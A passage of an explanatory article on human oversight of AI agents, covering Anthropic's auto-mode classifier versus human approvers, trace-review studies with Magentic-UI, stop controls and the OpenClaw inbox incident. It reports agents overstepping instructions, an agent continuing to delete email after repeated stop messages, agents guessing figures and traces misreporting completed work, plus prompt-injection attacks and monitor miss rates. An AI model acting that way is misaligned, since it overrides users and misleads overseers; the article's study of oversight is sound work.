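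The version of the classifier that Anthropic described in March worked in two stages. A quick yes-or-no pass leaned towards blocking, and a slower pass with written reasoning rechecked whatever the first had flagged. On 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff, the slower pass cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%.

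In most of those misses, the classifier correctly identified a dangerous step, such as overwriting the shared history of a project's code, but treated a vague instruction like "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to the code) as consent to it. In the invoice case, unlike a person looking at an ordinary prompt, the classifier would have the words "summary totals only" to compare with the email. But it wouldn't have the rows inside report.csv unless the agent's earlier actions revealed them.

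When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

To compare the classifier with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran regardless of the answer.

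The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and that the testers refused six that the classifier allowed.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
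| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a command had to pass both the classifier and the person, 943 commands (89.6%) would have been stopped, only six more than with the classifier alone (89.0%). If people and the classifier had missed commands independently of each other, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 that the classifier missed. They caught six, so those 116 commands may have been hard for people too.

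This calculation assumes that people would read no more carefully if the classifier had already dealt with most requests. They might read more carefully because they would see far fewer prompts. They might also do worse if, like Skitka's students, they took the lack of an automated warning as a sign that nothing was wrong.

Letting users overrule the classifier would be a much larger change. If they had the final say on all 937 blocked commands and judged them as the testers did, they would approve 800. A prompt saying that an automated check had blocked the command would presumably make them more cautious, but the experiment didn't test such a prompt. Auto mode offers something similar by letting users look through recently blocked actions and approve them for another try.

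Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to make the swap, so the people who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the others in their tasks or in how fast they clicked.

Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. If testers had kept up their early catch rate of 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143. Even at that rate, more than four in five testers would have approved the dangerous command.

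The testers' unsafe approval rate was 86.4% and the classifier's was 11.0%. Anthropic gives no legitimate approval rate for either in this experiment, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity or response bias. If the testers approved safe prompts at the 97% rate seen among ordinary users, which is only a rough guess, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their c about −1.5, meaning they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones and were strongly biased towards approval. If they approved only 86.4% of safe prompts, their d′ would be zero.

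With 1,053 people making one decision each, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The larger doubt is whether the testers behaved like people at work. They had no files, customers or passwords of their own to protect, and someone who expects a test environment to be harmless has little reason to refuse anything. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. It is unclear from the result which effect was stronger.

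The dangerous commands were also obviously dangerous, whereas an agent that oversteps in real work usually does something that looks like a sensible next step. Such actions are probably harder for both people and classifiers to catch. The testers saw only the ordinary prompt, which shows the text of a command. Other experiments would have to test whether a list of effects, a risk explanation or a reminder of the user's restrictions would have helped them.

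Anthropic sells Claude Code, built the classifier and commissioned the comparison. It also benefits when people are interrupted less, and it says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation. Willison gives the example of a third-party package whose instructions tell the agent that, before running the tests, it should download model files with a program that secretly steals data. As with `python3 setup.py`, a classifier that judges the command without knowing what the program does could miss the danger.

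Two outside companies have tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks, ten times each, that hid instructions in content the agent would read. None succeeded in auto mode, but even with no check at all, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The result is therefore mostly due to the models' own resistance and is weak evidence of how much the classifier adds.

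Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

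This comparison is observational. Users chose their own mode, and they may have kept manual approval for riskier work, which would raise the rate of harm in that mode even if the prompts were helping. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If attempts that the classifier blocked could trigger a flag, the auto mode group would include many sessions without harm, which would lower its rate. The figures agree with the experiment, but they don't show that switching modes would cut harm by more than half.

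### How many requests a reviewer can handle

If people catch less as prompts accumulate, asking about every action can stop fewer dangerous ones than asking about a few. In an invented example, an agent takes 200 actions that might deserve a prompt, and 10 of them are dangerous. Under one policy, the reviewer gets all 200 requests, soon starts clicking through them, and catches one of the dangerous actions. Under the other, software selects 20 requests, which include eight of the dangerous actions. The reviewer reads these properly and catches four. The second policy lets six dangerous actions through, including two that nobody reviewed, compared with nine under the first.

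Reviewers catch more dangers with the shorter list if the share of dangers it contains is larger than the long list's catch rate divided by the short list's. In the example, that is 10% divided by 50%, or 20%, so the 20 requests need to include more than two of the 10 dangers. With the testers' rates of 5% and 17%, the short list would need to contain more than 29% of the dangers. The real threshold would be higher, because a reviewer with a long list still catches dangers in the early requests at the better rate. If the catch rate fell only from 17% to 15%, the short list would need to contain more than 88% of the dangers, and asking about nearly everything could be the better policy.

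Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out in a simulation published in June. An AI model scores 125 agent actions for risk, and the system sends every action above a chosen score to a reviewer. The reviewer catches everything up to a certain number of requests, C, and then gets steadily worse. After ℓ requests, the chance of catching a danger is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

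With a capacity (C) of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. The best policy sends 64% of actions to the reviewer and lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action is sent. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sends 72% of actions and lets 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when every action is sent.

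An attacker could exploit this decline by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, when the policy sent the reviewer 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the policy sent only 26%, the attack did not succeed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

Turan states that the result follows from the assumed decline and that no people took part. The assumed reviewer is also far better at catching dangers than Anthropic's testers, who missed most of them even early in a session. The danger labels are also uncertain. One person labelled the 125 actions, and when Turan had an AI model judge them in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer, the three agreed only moderately. The simulation therefore supports the idea that there can be too many prompts, but it doesn't show how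 many is too many for a real person.

The answer also depends on how the software chooses what to ask about, and one way is to choose by what is at stake. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that run a live service. These users may do better than Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands while answering routine prompts about work that wasn't theirs. Someone about to change a live database has fewer requests to read and more to lose. In March, Anthropic said that auto mode would arguably be a step backwards for someone who already approves every action carefully. It gave no catch rate for such careful reviewers, so the advice is based on judgement. Users can write a standing rule that makes Claude Code ask before particular commands, such as those that deploy new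 code, even in auto mode.

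## Checking a finished task from the agent's record

An operator who lets an agent work with few interruptions has to judge the result afterwards. The usual evidence is the trace, the record of the agent's plan, steps, explanations and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors from the trace. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with AI agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, an open-source research system from Microsoft whose agents browse websites, run code and handle files.

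### Magentic-UI's screen and controls

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a screen with a list of the user's tasks on the left. The rest of the screen shows the current task, with the agent's text in one half and the browser it is using in the other. The text begins with the plan. Each plan step opens to show the individual actions, and a finished step folds up into a summary. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. When the task ends, a final answer appears below.

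The agent's plan is a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the plan and has to accept it before the agent starts, a process Mozannar and colleagues call co-planning. If the plan later fails, the system proposes a new one for the user to accept. The user can also pause the agent or take over by clicking in its browser, then hand control back.

Action approval depends on whether an action can be undone. Developers label each type of action in advance. The system always requires approval for an irreversible action, such as uploading a file, and never for a harmless one, such as scrolling. Clicking a button could be either, so an AI model determines whether approval is needed. In the first study, half of the participants thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, but several wanted approvals for payments. Four asked for a third option, besides yes and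 no, to tell the agent to do something else.

These controls can help a user who knows what is wrong. When Mozannar and colleagues had an AI model play a user who had a human-written plan for each task, the share of tasks completed rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, but a real operator has to discover the problem first.

### Ten wrong answers about aquarium passes

Participants in the first study ran three tasks at once and could edit the plans, take over and try again. Even so, one of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in a cart ended with the wrong result, as did five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers. People did worst when asked how much a family with two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old would save over four visits in a year by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. They got this wrong in ten of twelve attempts.

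The arithmetic is easy. If A, Y and T are the ticket prices for an adult, the five-year-old and the two-year-old, and P is the price of the pass, then

saving = 4 × (2A + Y + T) − P

Suppose an adult ticket costs $40, a youth ticket costs $30, the two-year-old gets in free and the pass costs $249. The family saves $191. If the agent can't find the youth price and guesses $25, it calculates correctly from that guess and reports $171, which looks just as believable.

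In six attempts, the agent guessed the youth price. Only three of the participants in those attempts noticed, and none of the three went on to get the right answer.

The adult price is uncertain too. Seattle Aquarium's *Plan Ahead Pricing* explains that tickets cost more on busy days and may go up as the date approaches. Each $1 change in the adult price changes the answer by $8. Three participants noticed that prices varied by day. One wanted the calculation to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price.

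The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that the agent consistently assumed the opposite for a children's museum in the same city. In both cases the agent made the assumption that took less effort, since the museum lists all its prices on one page, whereas residents must tick a box on the aquarium's site.

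The agent can even choose the wrong pass. According to Seattle Aquarium's *Membership*, the family pass cost $249 in November 2026, and children aged three and under get in free. A $199 pass covers two adults and one free guest per visit, so it would apparently also cover this family for $50 less. The study's participants saw earlier prices, but the problem is general. A screenshot of the family pass would prove that the agent had read the price correctly, but not that it had picked the right pass.

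Many participants reviewed only the final answer, or looked further only when something in it seemed wrong. Reviewers who work this way have no reason to check a sum of money that looks plausible. One participant saw that the agent was getting its prices from an unofficial website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it".

Reading the trace doesn't always help, because the agent writes part of it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes how software agents' traces mix tool calls and results with the agent's own commentary. In the pizza task, one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. According to the log, the cart held three items, and the participant believed this, but the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

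### Three shorter displays

A complete record can take longer to read than most people would accept. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, cite a test of Magentic-One, the system from which Microsoft developed Magentic-UI. Its five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, when asked to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. Reading those messages at 240 words a minute would take about half an hour.

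For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display explained the answer in a short text, with links to screenshots. The specification listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. The full trace was always available alongside.

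Participants judged whether the results of finished tasks were correct or incorrect, or answered that they had too little information to tell. For some tasks, the researchers also counted this last answer as right.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers judged correctly | Average review time | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes | 2.75 |
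| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes | 2.17 |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes | 2.08 |

The specification did best on errors and was the most popular on average, though two people ranked it last. The full trace was the least popular, with an average rank of 3.00. But when the researchers asked eight of the participants which display would best help them check an answer, the full trace came first.

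The comparison between displays is weak because each display was used for different tasks. One of the flowchart's wrong answers was a link to the wrong dog-genome files, which may be harder to check than a list of gyms. The scoring also favoured the citation display, because "too little information" counted as catching the error for both of its wrong answers but for only one of the two in each other display.

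For all three, participants spent about as long checking the tasks as they estimated they would need to do them themselves, which was between seven and eight minutes on average. The checking times include thinking aloud and filling in answers, so ordinary checking might be quicker.

### Why a sensible process persuades

Half of the participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer at least once because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". These participants judged whether the agent had chosen a good method, which it often had, but its errors were in how it carried the method out.

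A flowchart can reveal that an agent skipped a step, but it shows much less about whether a step was done well. One task asked for highly rated hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. A flowchart box for reading the reviews looks the same whether or not the agent checked that the reviewers had children. One participant did notice that no step looked for a mention of a child.

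Supporting evidence had a similar effect. Participants accepted wrong answers because they could see screenshots for each point, and some participants didn't open every screenshot. A screenshot of a real page may also give no information about pages the agent never visited. One participant complained that citations "force us to go on the same path" as the agent.

Hiding the process would be a mistake, though. Several participants found errors by comparing the agent's steps with what they would have done, and people using the specification went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation display. In some work, the method matters as much as the answer. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that asked agents to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. An agent used one fly to represent the whole group instead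 of averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the result passed the laboratory's automatic check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

### Faster and more confident, with the same errors missed

The third study tested a display that joined the specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot.

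Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this display and four with a close copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per task. After each judgement, they rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

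| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but participants caught no more errors. The whole gain came from two correct answers that people using the ordinary trace had rejected. With the loglinear correction, those two judgements alone raise sensitivity (d′) from about 1.4 to 2.2, so a d′ based on so few cases is weak evidence. The response bias (c) moved from about −0.6 to −1.0, meaning participants were more inclined to answer yes.

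The confidence ratings are more worrying. People using the ordinary trace were much less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so feeling unsure was a useful reason to check again. With the new display, people were about equally confident in both cases, so they could no longer rely on doubt to tell them which answers to recheck.

The ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers set them according to the agent's own account, so the display showed a green tick even when the trace falsely stated that the agent had met a requirement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these false ticks may have raised confidence. A column of green ticks also resembles a recommendation to accept the answer, although the study didn't test the ticks separately from the rest of the display. In the invoice case, a tick beside "summary totals only" would be useful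 only if whoever set it had opened report.csv.

One participant accepted a result because the plan, requirements and assumptions all made sense. But a list can state a task's requirements accurately and still be wrong about whether the agent met them.

Both displays might perform differently in everyday use than in the study. Many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have made the two displays' results more similar. Several said they wouldn't do this for an ordinary low-stakes task.

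### Hedges' g and what 12 people can show

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences between the displays as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely results are spread. Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau (2018), in *A review of effect sizes and their confidence intervals, Part I*, give the calculation:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / S

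M₁ and M₂ are the averages, S is the standard deviation within the groups, and J is a correction for small samples, which otherwise tend to exaggerate the effect. J is about 1 − 3/(4ν − 1), where ν is the number of observations minus two.

When people caught an error, they took 41 seconds less on average with the new display, and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds. Dividing −41 by 62 gives about −0.67, where the minus sign means less time with the new display. With 26 such judgements, J is 0.97 and g is −0.65. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau warn against applying these labels rigidly. Whether 41 seconds matters depends on how many tasks an operator has to check.

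Each estimate comes with a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Effect of the new display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken when catching an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The data are therefore compatible with no gain in speed. They are also compatible with either a large improvement or a moderate loss in accuracy, so the study doesn't rule out that such a display can help people find errors.

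The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence barely excludes zero, and it may be too narrow. The analysis compares 11 missed errors under each display, and the formula treats all 22 as independent, although they came from at most 12 people judging four wrong answers. The two sets of misses may also involve different people and questions. The result is a good reason to measure confidence in larger studies, and to be wary of an interface when the only evidence for it is that people say it makes them feel surer.

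Settling the question of accuracy would take a much larger study. Researchers would need about 80 judgements of wrong answers per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 54% to 75%, even if every judgement were independent. This study had 24. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge its low statistical power, and their sample size is ordinary for the field. Caine's *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* found that 12 was the most common sample size at the 2014 meeting of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Ortloff (2025) cites a count in which only 5 of 519 experimental papers at CHI had used a power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs.

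Small samples are much better at uncovering problems. A difficulty that affects one user in five has a 93% chance of turning up at least once among 12 people. The aquarium result is also strong for such a small sample. If ten of twelve attempts fail, the true failure rate for similar people on that task is probably between 55% and 95%. That range may not hold for other people, other tasks or newer agents.

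### What a record should help an operator find

Two newer tools show that a better layout can help people find things in a trace. In a test with eight participants, answers to questions about a trace were 93% accurate with *AgentGUI* (2026) and 80% accurate with an existing dashboard. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports that VibeTrace, a visual display of coding agents' traces, raised accuracy from 76% to 95% and made answers faster.

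These results are compatible with the Magentic-UI studies because the tasks differ. The AgentGUI test measured how well people understood a trace and looked up information in it. The VibeTrace test also covered locating errors and their causes, but someone asked to locate an error already knows there is one. An operator checking a finished task has to decide whether there is an error, and the evidence may not be in the trace. In the third study, one wrong answer was that no film by a particular actress met the user's criteria. To refute it, a reviewer would have to find the film the agent had missed.

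For this reason, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that displays also show what the agent did not do, such as sources it didn't open and information it looked for but couldn't find. In their third study, every participant thought the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task. With such a display, an operator with limited time could focus on the most likely gaps, starting with any figure the agent had estimated, and open the full record only for those.

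No display can show whether a result is correct if the operator hasn't decided what counts as correct. In the first study, people added dishes after seeing the menu and changed the format of a list after seeing it finished. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided this was "probably good enough". Checking these results against a requirements list written at the start would misjudge some of them, and asking about every choice in advance would tire people. Participants wanted to correct an assumption when they came across it and have the agent continue from that step instead of restarting the task.

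## Watching, pausing and stopping a running agent

Some mistakes cause damage before the task is finished, so an operator may have to intervene while the agent is still working. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, tried to step in and couldn't. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes instructions by chat message, to sort her email. The agent ran on a Mac mini, and she was following it from her phone.

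### The OpenClaw inbox incident

Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts about the incident and described her screenshot of the conversation. Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent's software replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary to make room for new text. Yue said the instruction to wait was lost during compaction. The agent then started clearing the inbox. A comment on one of its commands read "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for a list of emails to keep.

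At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent carried on. She ran to the Mac mini. In a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026), she later told the agent that it stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host". It is unclear how many emails the agent deleted. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) gives the number as hundreds, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete them. All these accounts rely on Yue's own posts and screenshots.

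One failure came before the agent deleted any email. The instruction to wait was a stated restriction that existed only in the conversation, and nothing else restricted the agent once compaction removed it. If software had given the agent read-only access, or held every deletion for approval, compaction would have made no difference. The agent later promised Yue in the chat that it wouldn't happen again, but nothing enforced that promise either.

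The other failure was that Yue had no stop control she could use from her phone. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026) quotes a reply to Yue claiming that OpenClaw aborts its work if the user sends only the word "stop", and that the user must repeat it if several tasks are waiting. Yue never sent the word alone, so the program presumably passed her messages to the model as ordinary chat. One reason to require the word alone is that a user may write "stop archiving the newsletters" without wanting to end the whole run. But someone in a panic is unlikely to remember the exact keyword, and a stop button would avoid the problem.

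Within days, OpenClaw added more stop phrases, including "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that", according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). Yue's message at 6:01 should have worked if this change had already been in place. The list does not include "Stop don't do anything", and a stop phrase still has to be sent on its own.

Yue noticed the problem after the agent had begun deleting emails, so even a perfect stop button would have saved only the emails it hadn't yet reached. An enforced hold would have prevented all the deletions.

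### What each control needs in order to work

The stop control that the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk systems, like any other control, prevents a harm only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to reach the control + time for it to take effect < time until the harm is done

Some harms build up gradually. If an agent deletes 50 emails a minute and the operator takes four minutes to stop it, the operator loses 200 emails but saves the rest. A single payment goes through all at once, so stopping the agent even one second too late doesn't prevent it.

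Stopping is only one of the controls an operator may need, and each works under different conditions.

| Control | What it does | What must be true for it to work in time |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds the agent before its next step and keeps its place | The steps are short, and nothing outside the agent keeps moving in the meantime |
| Stop | Ends the run | The command reaches the program that runs the agent, and covers waiting tasks and any other processes the agent started |
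| Take over | Lets a person do the next steps by hand | The agent gives up control, and the person has the skill and knows the current state of the work |
| Change the proposed action | Replaces the agent's next action with a corrected one | The original action hasn't run yet, and the software runs the corrected version |
| Undo | Restores the earlier state | A copy of that state exists, and nobody has acted on the change |
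| Revoke authority | Takes away the agent's access to a service | The service checks access at every action, and the agent has no other way in |

Revoking authority can work even when the agent's own program doesn't respond. Yue might have been able to withdraw the agent's access in her email account's settings without going to the Mac mini, although finding the right setting also takes time. Taking over demands the most from the person. Magentic-UI users can do it with a click, but clicking doesn't show them what the agent has already done.

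An undo function could reverse a large share of agents' actions. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an AI model classified only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls as irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, though that is still about 8,000 calls. The model classified each call separately, so it could miss harm caused by several reversible steps together. Operators also have to notice a change before they can undo it.

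### The emergency stop in a self-driving laboratory

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory that combines several of these controls. In a trial reported in November, researchers filled 28 small wells, most with different mixtures for making an azo compound of the kind used as orange dye. An AI agent then chose which wells to measure (each measurement is called an injection), sent them to an instrument that identifies the molecules in a sample, and interpreted the results.

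Before the agent could start, a researcher had to approve the objective, the method, the allowed wells, the amount to inject and the maximum number of injections. Software then checked every request against the approved limits, so the agent didn't need permission for each injection. The limits were in a record outside the conversation, so compaction couldn't remove them as it had removed Yue's instruction.

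The researcher also had three ways to intervene during the run:

- Turning off "Agent execution" blocks the agent before its next action that would change anything.
- "Stop" cancels whatever the agent is doing in its current turn.
- "E-STOP", the emergency stop, refuses new injections and keeps new results from waking the agent until a person releases it.

None of these interrupts an injection already running on the instrument. That is probably acceptable in this laboratory, since an injection uses a tiny amount of liquid and ends by itself within minutes. But the emergency stop acts only on the agent, so on a robot that heats or mixes chemicals, the same design would let a dangerous step finish. Anyone used to the red buttons on factory machines would expect it to stop the machine. The listed effects of the E-STOP also don't include clearing the instrument's queue, which can hold 20 runs.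 A full queue would take five hours at 15 minutes per run, the figure Liu and colleagues used in their simulations.

During the trial, the agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 requests, all in the first 52 minutes. One was an attempt to start an injection before the researcher had enabled the agent. Most of the others were duplicates or conflicts over the instrument. Later the researcher sent no message for almost eight and a half hours, while the agent submitted 13 wells. Enforced limits made that absence reasonable, since nobody could have watched attentively for so long.

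Nobody used Stop or the E-STOP in the physical trial, however, so it doesn't show how well a person could intervene. About 20 minutes after approving the plan, the researcher decided to have every well measured and to raise the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved plan, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record, outside the approval step. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, and the change caused no harm. But a limit that someone can change this way gives less protection than the approval screen appears to.

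### People overseeing OpenAI's Operator

An operator has to notice a problem before using any of these controls. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this with 22 people and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf. They built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern (a design that manipulates users), such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data or a confusingly worded question. Each participant did eight tasks alone and oversaw Operator on the other eight, without knowing that the study was about manipulation.

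The overseers watched recordings. They could pause a video, let it continue to signal approval, or skip it to signal disagreement. The study therefore tested whether people noticed problems, not whether they could react in time. A live agent may click "buy" before the overseer has decided whether to stop it.

People working alone avoided the 16 dark patterns 72% of the time on average, while people overseeing Operator avoided them 85% of the time. Tang and colleagues report an improvement in 14 tasks, but in four of those both groups had a 100% avoidance rate. Overseers did better in ten tasks and worse in two.

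Part of the gain came from the agent. When Tang and colleagues earlier tested Operator without an overseer, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. If the agent behaved the same way in the recordings, an overseer could get most of the 11 right by letting the video play. The table shows the other five, which depended more on the overseer.

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing |
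|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Average of these five | 33% | 54% |
| Average of the other 11 | 90% | 98% |

Overseers improved on most of the five but still fell for the manipulation nearly half the time. Each condition had only about 11 people per task, so one person's decision could shift a rate by about nine percentage points.

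The overseers may also have been more cautious rather than better at spotting manipulation. They often ended a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and so avoided manipulations they hadn't identified. Every website in the study was manipulative, so this caution usually helped. Without ordinary websites for comparison, the results don't show how often they would have stopped an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

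Overseeing also narrowed people's attention. Several participants looked only at the product Operator had selected and missed manipulative claims about the others. One said, "I did not even see other ones." Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when overseeing and 59% when working alone. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the narrower attention described in the interviews could explain it.

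The screen showed the agent's text beside its browser, and eight participants described switching between them and often missing quick changes. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Tang and colleagues conclude that the layout increased mental load, although they base this on interviews and didn't measure it. They suggest putting short explanations and highlights on the web page itself, so that people have only one place to look.

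When Operator asked for confirmation, participants almost always examined the action. Between requests, they tended to accept what the agent did unless something looked odd. A supervisor who knew where the agent was likely to fail would have a better idea of when to look closely.

### Showing people where an agent is likely to fail

Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, tried to give people this knowledge before the agent started. In their model of the problem, a person can take over from an agent at any step, for a fixed number of steps and at a cost c. Taking over is worthwhile when

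V(take over) − V(leave the agent) > c

where V is the total reward the person can expect from each choice. The difficulty is that the person doesn't know how the agent will behave, and so can't estimate the second value well.

Their solution was to show people a few recorded episodes of the agent's behaviour. To choose the episodes, the researchers trained a simple prediction model on each candidate set and tested whether it could predict what the agent did in other situations. The score for a set S was

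Score(S) = average of log P(a | s)

where P(a | s) is the probability the model gave to the agent's actual action, a, in situation s. A set scores well if it contains enough information to predict the agent's behaviour elsewhere. There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so a search program repeatedly combined parts of the best ones.

The researchers tested the method with 160 participants and a simulated car on a four-lane highway. The car drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it used a crude policy built around a single action, either accelerating or slowing down. Participants watched five episodes from either a high-scoring or a low-scoring set. They then saw ten pairs of clips, each clip paused partway through, and chose the one in each pair where they would take over. Five of the pairs had a known right answer, and people who had seen the high-scoring set did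 better on these (p = 0.02).

This is encouraging, but the participants had an easier job than a real operator. They knew they had to take over in one of two clips, and the clip stopped just before the mistake. An operator must decide whether to take over at all, while the agent keeps moving. The study also lacked comparison groups that saw no episodes or only read "this car drives badly in the left lane".

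The score gives no extra weight to situations in which a takeover would matter. Menkes and colleagues give the example of a car that changes lanes for no reason on an empty road. Predicting this lane change improves the score but doesn't help a person prevent an accident. In an earlier pilot, they found that participants who saw a summary with crashes in it gave the crashes too much weight. They expected the agent to crash and paid little attention to its speed or lane changes.

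Yue's weeks of testing gave her a misleading sample of the agent's behaviour because they didn't include a large inbox. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes her saying that she "got overconfident" because the workflow had gone well on the test inbox. A better trial would have included an inbox large enough to trigger compaction.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

People who use an agent for months build up such a picture for themselves, and Anthropic's data suggests that they supervise differently as a result. The share of Claude Code sessions that ran without any manual approval rose from about 20% among new users to over 40% among people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

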